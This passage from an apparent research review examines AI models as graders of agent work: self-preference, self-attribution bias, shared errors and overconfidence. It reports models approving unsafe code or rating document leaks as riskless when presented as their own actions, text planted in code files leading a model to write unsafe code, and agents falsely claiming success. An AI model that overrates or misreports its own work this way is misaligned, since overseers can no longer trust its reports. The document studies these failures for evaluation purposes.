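With the procedure, all three models missed far fewer faults and located them more accurately, but they also failed more correct conversations. GPT-OSS-20B had a false-pass rate of only 3.1%, but it failed over 80% of the correct conversations, so a company would still have to read nearly all the conversations. Llama-3.3-70B balanced the two kinds of error much better, missing only 6.1% of the faults while failing few additional correct conversations.

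### Twenty-five conversations with human labels

To check the whole collection, Burdisso and colleagues looked for a model that could answer the same questions as the volunteers. They tried 13 combinations of model and settings on three kinds of task. They excluded those that used Gemma4-31B, which had generated the conversations, and kept the best of the rest, which used Qwen3.6-35B. They then tested it on two other kinds of task, using only the 25 conversations that several people had judged.

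Agreement on whether the described fault was present was 0.71 between the model and a person and 0.59 between two people. These figures are Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less affected when one verdict is much more common than the other. The difference does not necessarily mean that the model agrees with people better than they agree with one another.

The sample is much too small to show that the model agrees with a person more than two people agree with each other. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between two people runs from 0.28 to 0.86, which covers both poor and very good agreement. Burdisso and colleagues sensibly claim only that the model is within the range of human agreement. On locating the start of the fault, two people agreed more closely (0.89) than the model and a person did (0.82).

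The results on all 428 conversations reveal more about the model's mistakes, although the researchers used some of those conversations to choose the model. It confirmed 85% of the real faults, compared with 91% for people, but none of the invented faults in correct conversations. It had the most trouble when the agent followed the procedure for a closely related task, such as searching for a hotel instead of booking one, or followed the right procedure but added a distracting habit.

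### Where models match people

Model graders agree most closely with human raters when the question is narrow and the grader has the material needed to answer it. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.85 between model graders and linguists on four questions about voice agents: whether the agent stuck to the policy and the tool results, whether it said names and amounts correctly, whether it moved the call forward, and whether it was brief enough to follow by ear. The researchers, who work at ServiceNow, had first tested their prompts on labelled examples and rewritten them where the graders made mistakes.

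*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a similar result for τ²-bench's airline tasks. The model received notes on what the agent had to achieve in each conversation, and its kappa with a human rater ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. Each kappa comes from only nine or ten conversations.

The DialFork results fit this pattern, since models found faults much more easily when they had the procedure. The hearing tests may fit it too. For most of its voice agents, EVA-Bench gives the audio grader the text the agent was supposed to say, so the grader can check each name against it. In the Salesforce test, Gemini had no such text and missed names that were hard to hear over the noise.

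The results are much worse for judging whether an agent took proper care before an irreversible action, counting the turns it needed to recover from an error, noticing clipped audio, and deciding which of two service calls went better. Clearer instructions may fix some of this. The linguists agreed with the graders on policy, which suggests that models can judge an agent's conduct when the instructions are clear, so the poor safety scores in telecom may be due more to a vague rubric on handovers than to the models. But a company shouldn't assume this without checking its own calls, because a mistake here can make a customer lose their phone number.

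The Salesforce raters disagreed too much on natural delivery, adapting to the caller's pace and overall fidelity to provide a standard. A better model wouldn't help, because the company can't find out whether a model grades these qualities well until it rewrites the rubric so that its own raters agree.

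## Do models favour their own answers?

A model that makes mistakes when grading other agents' work may make more when grading its own. Self-preference is the tendency to score one's own text above equally good text by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's may be right, and a model that misses an error in its own answer might have missed the same error in another model's.

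### Recognising one's own text

The best-known early experiment is reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles drawn from a set of 2,000. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without names, and asked it to choose the better one. In a separate prompt, they asked which of the two it had written. Swapping the order of the summaries changed Llama 2's choice in 89% of pairs and GPT-4's in 25%, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders to offset this position bias.

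GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own. To check whether the favoured summaries were better, the researchers hired 20 people to compare them. These readers chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 favoured its own by a much larger margin.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained and untrained models, those that recognised their own text better also preferred it more, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition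 causes the preference.

They also told the models who had written each summary. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary labelled as their own even when the label was false. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the labels made no clear difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that such labels bias a grader's scores. A company can easily leave the agent's name out of the grading prompt, but that doesn't help with self-attribution bias, where the conversation itself presents the work as the model's own.

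It's doubtful how much of this applies to a grader that reads one conversation at a time. When GPT-4 saw a single summary and had to say whether it was the author, it almost always said no. It put the probability that it was the author at about 4% for its own summaries and about 20% for Llama 2's.

### Familiar text

A rival explanation doesn't need recognition at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models favour text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model would have been likely to write the same words:

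perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one, given those before it. If the model gave every one a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like a preference for its own text.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people chose between two chatbots' answers. For each model, they compared how often it agreed with people who preferred its answer and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred its answer, or 94.5%. It agreed in 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other answer, or 42.4%. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight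 models tested. Three of the others were slightly biased against their own answers.

In one of the disputed cases, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed some common blue things, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human judge preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer is wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the 0.52. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the 278 where they didn't may include many in which the answers were close in quality and another grader might often have sided with GPT-4.

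The familiarity test used six smaller models. Most of them tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, most chose their own answers about as often as other models'. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They later found the same preference for familiar text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but without human ratings of those models' own answers.

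Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a grader compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preferences and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. The grader also leaned towards English answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

### Unearned credit

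*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fix a weakness in both of these experiments. A model is most likely to back its own bad answer on a question it couldn't solve, and on such a question it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, whoever wrote them.

They begin by splitting a model's overall bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × (1 − recognised merit)

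Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own answer is better. Unearned credit is the average probability that the model picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Recognised merit is the corresponding average when its answer is better.

Suppose a model's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, its unearned credit is 0.35 and its recognised merit is 0.8. Its bias is then 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02. The model looks almost unbiased because it wrongly prefers its own answer in 14% of comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 12%, so the errors nearly cancel out. But when its own answer is worse, it still chooses that answer 35% of the time.

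A high value for unearned credit doesn't prove self-preference either. A model may misread a policy that allows refunds within thirty days of delivery and count from the purchase date instead. It would then refuse a valid refund and later pass its own refusal, but it would also pass the same refusal by any other agent.

### Swapping in someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues separate the two causes with a control. They take a question on which the model's answer was worse than a reference answer and record the probability that the model backs its own. Then they replace its answer with one by another model that also lost to the reference, keep the question and the reference the same, and ask again:

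excess = P(backs its own worse answer) − P(backs another model's worse answer)

If the model is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal, so the excess should be close to zero. When several other models also gave worse answers, the researchers average over those models.

They repeated four earlier studies of self-preference this way, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column is calculated from the other two figures.

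| Task | Grader | Backs its own worse answer | Backs another model's worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Maths (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Maths (MATH500) | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
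| Programming (MBPP+) | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Most of the apparent favouritism disappears when a model's support for its own worse answers is compared with its support for other models' worse answers. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, backed its own worse answers 41.4% of the time and other models' worse answers slightly more often.

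Roytburg and colleagues summarise this with a figure of 89.6%, but describe the figure in two incompatible ways. In their abstract, it seems to be the share of self-preference that remains after the control. Elsewhere, they attribute 89.6% of apparent self-preference to uncertainty about hard questions and only 10.4% to real self-preference. Their results support the second reading. Excluding the news summaries, the control reduces unearned credit by an average of 89.6% across 50 combinations of model and dataset, and average unearned credit falls from 38.8 points to 4.8.

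The excess averaged 4.8 points, but it was much larger in some combinations. It was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54. For general requests, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own worse answers more than twice the probability it gave other models' worse answers. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, but they also made fewer errors to test it on, and the maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers.

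Models can also favour their own reasoning. In one check on the maths, programming and knowledge tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the grader, so that mainly the reasoning differed. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still favoured their own versions by 8 to 13 points on average. The other eight models didn't favour theirs.

Panickssery and colleagues originally found self-preference in news summaries like these. With the control, GPT-4 backed its own worse summaries much less often than other models' worse summaries. This probably doesn't mean that GPT-4 undervalues its own summaries. The replacements may have been better than GPT-4's, because they came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and the control ensures only that each one lost to the reference. GPT-5 decided which summary was worse, and summaries don't have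 a single right answer as maths problems do.

Asking the grader to reason step by step before its verdict doesn't reliably stop it from favouring its own answers. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B had an excess of −2.8 points when it answered directly and 18.4 points when it reasoned first.

The control affects which grader a company should choose. If most unearned credit came from self-preference, using any other developer's model would remove it, but if most of it comes from hard questions, an outside grader helps only when it can answer the questions the agent got wrong.

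### Grading against a checklist

Most service graders answer fixed questions about one conversation instead of comparing two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, on yes-or-no questions of this kind.

On two of their three tests, a program supplied the right answers. In one, the grader had to say whether a text followed instructions such as "no commas". In the other, it had to say whether a piece of code would pass a given test. The third used medical chats, with questions written by people. For each grader, Pombal and colleagues calculated a ratio:

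self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own work / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The comparison leaves out models from the grader's own family, which get a separate ratio.

| Grader | Instructions | Code | Medical chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
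| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is alarming but easy to misread. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio doesn't mean it made many errors. The two false-pass rates also cover different mistakes, since a strong model's remaining bugs are likely to be subtle, while a weak model's code may fail in ways any grader can see. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio in the table includes no control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

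The differences in the other columns are smaller. None of these five graders' ratios for instructions is clearly different from 1, given the margin of error. On the medical chats, GPT-5 rated its own work about 4 points higher than a panel of models did, while Claude Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick were somewhat harder on their own work than on others'. The panel's majority vote determined the right answers, and the panel included Claude Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick but not GPT-5, so this comparison isn't quite even.

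Models favoured their own answers much more when they compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a list, so results from paired comparisons probably overstate the problem for a company that grades conversations one at a time. On the medical chats, the bias was also stronger for questions about communication and about referring people to emergency care than for questions about accuracy. A service scorecard has similar questions about tone and about handing a customer to a person, and a model's grades of its own work deserve the least trust on those questions.

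### Relatives and strangers

A company often has a contract with only one AI developer, so if it doesn't want a model to grade itself, it might use another model from the same developer. The evidence on whether such graders are biased is mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that graders favoured the output of related models in much the same way as their own. But when Roytburg and colleagues excluded replacement answers written by models related to the grader, their results hardly changed. If graders strongly favoured related models, the excess should have grown.

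Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Because every model graded the text of all five, Żatuchin could separate three effects: how appealing each model's text was to the graders overall, how strongly each grader leaned towards model-written text, and whether graders treated their own text differently after accounting for the first two effects.

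Models favoured their own text little more than they favoured other models' text. For products, they chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a 5-point advantage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, showed no sign of favouring each other.

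All five graders did strongly prefer model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The same preference could inflate the AI agent's ratings on a measure such as Intercom's CX Score, and switching to another developer's model as the grader wouldn't help. This evidence comes from product descriptions rather than service conversations, though, and from models that are now old.

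### When the outside grader makes the same mistakes

Shared taste is less dangerous than shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Their starting point is a formula built like Cohen's kappa:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap between two models is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose an agent and an outside grader would each misapply the refund policy in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and both would be wrong in about 10 cases. The grader could catch the other 90 of the agent's mistakes.

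Now suppose both are wrong in 70 cases. Each is wrong alone in another 30, so both are right in 870 and the overlap is 0.94. The error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The grader is as accurate as before, but it can catch only 30 of the agent's 100 mistakes.

Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The graders passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

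Across all nine graders, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. This is partly because good models give the same correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations remained between 0.35 and 0.65. The pattern held for similar models in general, not only related ones, so a grader from a different company may still make the same errors.

A comparison of 130 models suggests that this may get worse, because the more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that they found correlations and didn't show that similarity causes lenient grading. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are well behind today's. A company can find out whether two current models would misread the same refund policy in the same way only by giving both of them the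 policy.

Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on each question. This reduced self-preference but didn't remove it, and the vote was usually more accurate than a single grader. The gain came mainly from including good graders and less from mixing families, so a company with one very good outside grader may gain little by adding four mediocre ones. Voting also won't correct a misunderstanding that all five graders share.

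### Hiding who wrote it

If a model favours text it recognises, another remedy is to disguise the text. Mahbub and Feng tried this in 2025 with questions about long reading passages, and Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their control. Replacing two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms made it somewhat less likely to back that answer when it was wrong. Having the grader paraphrase the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, made it more likely to back its own wrong answer. With no difference in style, the grader apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

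Chen and colleagues had more success when they rewrote both answers in one style. Żatuchin reports that this cut self-preference by a third to a half. But rewriting the style doesn't correct factual mistakes, so an agent that wrongly treats a customer as having missed the deadline will still grade its refusal as correct, however the refusal is worded.

The control also casts doubt on how much the models favoured their own answers in the first place. On the reading questions, Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout backed its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers, but the other two models backed their own less often.

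Rewriting the agent's messages is usually unsafe in customer service, and riskier than in a reading test, because the grader may have to judge the exact words. "Your refund is on its way" is a false promise if the payment failed. Paraphrasing it as "we are looking into your refund" makes it harmless, so the grader would pass a conversation that should fail. Removing the agent's name and the model's name from the transcript is safe.

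### Measuring it on service conversations

None of these experiments used customer-service conversations in which an agent calls tools and changes records. A company can run the missing one itself, using simulated customers and database checks of the kind found in τ-bench. It builds one agent on model A and another on model B, gives both the same tasks, and keeps the tasks that both failed. Each model then grades all the failed conversations in fresh prompts, with the same instructions and evidence. The false-pass rates might look like this:

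| Failed conversations by | Passed by grader A | Passed by grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45% | 30% |
| Agent B | 40% | 35% |

Żatuchin's method for separating the effects works here too. The models pass an average of 40% of their own failures and 35% of each other's, so self-preference adds 5 percentage points. Grader A is also more lenient, passing an average of 42.5% of failures compared with 32.5% for grader B.

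If the company uses agent A and switches from grader A to grader B, the false-pass rate falls by 15 points. Ending self-grading accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 10 come from grader B being stricter with every agent. If the company compared only the two rates for agent A, it would credit the whole improvement to the grader's independence. If it used agent B instead, switching from grader B to grader A would raise the false-pass rate from 35% to 40%, even though grader B favours its own answers.

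The company should fill in the same table for conversations that went well, because grader B may simply fail more conversations of every kind.

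## Asking an agent to judge work it has just done

Self-preference depends on who wrote the text a model is grading, but a verdict can also depend on how the prompt presents that text. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same action more favorably when the prompt presents it as the model's own side of the conversation rather than as material to examine.

Asking an agent to grade a chat at the end of that chat takes one extra question. It costs less than grading it separately because the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation.

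### One action, three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the downside of this convenience. The researchers came from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. They report testing ten models but list eleven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The developers of those three have since released newer models.

Each model rated actions in the same reply that produced them, in a later turn of the same conversation, and in a new conversation, where the action appeared in the user's message with no author named.

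The clearest result comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. The model writes a patch to fix a fault, and the software's own tests show whether it works. Ratings given in a fresh conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the rating was in the same reply as the patch and 0.92 when it came in a later turn. Given one working and one failing patch, the grader would therefore rank them wrongly about once in 100 times in a fresh conversation and 11 times in 100 in the same reply.

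These figures are for a single model, which Khullar and colleagues identify as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. They found the bias in every model they studied, but some models did not show it on some tasks.

The researchers also tested security. In one setting, text planted in the code files led the model to write unsafe code, and the researchers then asked it whether to approve that code. In one comparison, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when judging it as its own. In another setting, the model handled a company's email and could send confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Cases where it switched from a low rating in a fresh conversation to a high one for its own action were five to ten times rarer.

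### Why bad work gains most

Failing patches gained more than working ones, which moved their ratings closer together. Raising the pass mark would be a simple fix only if every rating had risen by the same amount. For example, a working patch might get a 9 and a failing one a 4 in a fresh conversation, but a 9.5 and a 7 in the agent's own conversation. With a pass mark of 7, the failing patch would pass only in the agent's own conversation.

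Part of the reason may be the scale, because a score that is already 9 can't rise much. The agent's earlier text may matter too. When the agent misunderstands a fault, its messages explain the patch in terms of that misunderstanding, and the explanation is still in its context when it grades. Both reasons are conjecture, since Khullar and colleagues leave the cause open.

A related experiment helps explain how a model can miss an error that it is able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. When a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3, the model corrected the sum. When the "3" was in its own reply, it stopped there. Tsui measured the difference as a blind spot:

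blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases where the user made the error and in 28% of cases where the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training, where developers use polished example answers, hardly any of which make a mistake and then correct it. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the models' average blind spot by 89%, so they could often correct the mistake when prompted to reconsider it.

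Natural errors were much harder to fix this way. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. Moving an agent's work into a fresh conversation can help it catch errors it knows how to recognise, but it would miss many of its real errors even in someone else's work.

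### The author's name and extra reasoning

In Khullar and colleagues' tests, telling the model that somebody else did the work did little to remove the bias. They presented the same unsafe code in a fresh conversation and said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Putting the code in the model's own earlier turn changed the ratings far more.

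Position alone wasn't enough to cause the bias either. When the researchers inserted another model's code as if the grader had written it, the bias often shrank or disappeared. They conclude that the grader in some way recognises its own work. The result also makes it unlikely that the follow-up question merely invites kinder ratings, because it would then have raised the ratings of other models' code too.

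Labels naming the author swayed some graders in the self-preference experiments, so leaving the name out is sensible. But this won't correct the bias of an agent that grades at the end of its own chat.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about unsafe code and found that more reasoning neither reduced nor increased the bias consistently. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suspect this was a side effect of the software removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so that what the model graded no longer quite matched what it had produced.

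Tsui's reasoning models, by contrast, had a small blind spot or none, and some did better with errors in their own replies. But Tsui's models could go back over a calculation while still answering, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of finished work. A model can use extra reasoning either to recheck a step or to defend the result.

### A grader that passes the wrong test

A careful company tests a grader on examples with known answers before using it. Saved examples are convenient for this, but they usually come from people, an older agent or another developer's model. In the code experiment, a test on such examples would have missed the grader's weaker performance on its own patches. Its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-reply and later-turn formats when it rated another model's patches, compared with the 0.89 and 0.92 given above for its own.

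Confusion about which model produced these figures affects this comparison. By one description, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated GPT-5's code, so the gap may partly reflect the change of grader. But the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 on the model's own code doesn't depend on that, and comparisons across many pairs of models show the largest shifts when models rated their own work.

Suppose a company tests its grader on an old agent's conversations and chooses a pass mark of 7, which lets through 5% of the bad ones. If the new agent then scores its own bad conversations two points too high, many that should have got a 5 or 6 will pass. Repeating the test on the old agent's conversations would still give 5%.

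Saved examples can even make a lenient grader look harsh. Khullar and colleagues gave ten models essays on ethical questions and falsely presented them as the models' own. Seven models rated the essays as more harmful than when no author was given. Gemma 3 was harsher by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74. But when models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas and rated those, the shift towards leniency tended to be largest for their own stories.

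In a useful test, the current agent produces new work and then grades it in the format the company will use. The company has to repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, because the saved work will have come from a different model.

### Predicting success before, during and after

A fresh conversation reduces self-attribution bias, but the grader may still be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

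Before the work started, an agent read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, an agent gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, a separate agent, using the same model in a fresh conversation, read the task and the finished patch and estimated whether the patch was correct.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
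| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate at 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate afterwards, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate when it reviewed the finished patches. The models' estimates also poorly distinguished failed patches from successful ones. In the ordinary review, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

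Estimates made after seeing the patch were no better than those made beforehand, which had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. With 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be certain, but one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how a finished patch can mislead. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it would need the exact name of a setting in another program. Afterwards, the reviewer saw a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

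The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail. A company that stopped every agent whose confidence dropped would be about as likely to stop one that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

These results differ from the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found, also using a fresh conversation. Different models and tasks probably explain much of the gap. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older model had failed, and their failing patches may have been easier to recognise. Grading in a fresh conversation removes one source of error, but accuracy still depends mostly on how hard the failures are to spot.

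### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance that the patch worked. The average estimates fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, though they stayed well above the true rates. The share of failing patches given at least a 70% chance of success dropped from 72% to 45%.

In one task, a patch had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

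Lower estimates aren't necessarily better informed, however. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the search didn't help it tell them apart. Adjusting its ordinary estimates with a simple formula would have brought them closer to the true rate than the search did. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that both found real bugs, although neither difference is statistically reliable. The search also cost more, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

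Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small comparison of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a higher average confidence than Gemini's (74% versus 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own (91% versus 72%). All four averages were too high.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) also reports that graders did better when they gave a verdict, checked it for a named bias, such as deferring to an authority, and then judged again. In most combinations of model and bias, this worked better than warning the grader in advance or having a separate model, trained for the purpose, criticise the verdict. The biases tested don't include leniency towards the grader's own work, so a company still has to check whether the method reduces it.

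### Confidence over a long task

Customer-service agents often make many tool calls. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether agents judge their chances of success better as tool calls give them more evidence. Ten models worked through 499 programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call, and again after submitting their answer.

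All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which was justified, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than the others and sometimes worse.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes an agent that regained confidence without good reason. Claude Opus 4.6 was processing an expense claim for $10,350. At step 124 of 210, it noticed that the bill was dated a day early, called the work a partial success and planned to correct the date. By step 165 it was much more confident, and it later claimed success, but the task failed the final check.

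The number of steps an agent takes can predict its success better than the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared small agents' attempts at the same simulated household task. In one test, a rule based only on step count had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for stated confidence. Its lead was smaller in another test. Customer-service companies already have this kind of data in their logs.

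Frequent questions may also make an agent worse at its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as agents had to report their uncertainty in more elaborate ways. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, whichever method it used.

Some models became more cautious after failing. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine small programming jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and told them how each accepted job turned out. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs and earned more, but they became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do. A service agent that gets the same kind of feedback might hand more customers to human staff without getting much better at choosing which ones to hand over.

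### Models that underrate themselves

Overconfidence is common but not universal. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, on average, estimated its chance of success at 17% when it was 75% of the way through its work, but it succeeded on 27% of the tasks.

Claude Opus 5 is a more recent exception. In an informal test where coding agents had to rebuild existing programs, it usually rated its results more than ten points too low when asked in a later turn how it had done. It gave itself 86% for two attempts that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself in the same test.

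Opus 5 also overrated some of its work. On one very difficult program, both agents guessed about 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. So a model can underrate its good work and greatly overrate its worst, and an average wouldn't show this. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers, because asking how well someone did can imply that something went wrong. Two older agents overrated themselves by about 20 points, but they gave their scores in the same reply as the work, so the difference could come from the model or from the format.

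There is also some evidence for asking the agent at the end. Several Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment got significantly better at telling success from failure when they reflected on their submitted answers. A company shouldn't assume that a new model will either fail or succeed at judging its own work.

### How much a fresh conversation helps

The most direct comparison of reviews in the original conversation and in a new one is inconclusive. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model look for them. A review in a new conversation had an F1 of 28.6%, and a single review in the original conversation had 27.1%, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the original conversation did worse, at 21.7%.

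Song first reported that the fresh conversation beat every alternative, but later excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its records came from the model. The remaining records don't contain the model's raw output either. The result is weak evidence, but it doesn't support asking an agent to check its work again in the same chat. Even the best reviews missed over 70% of the errors.

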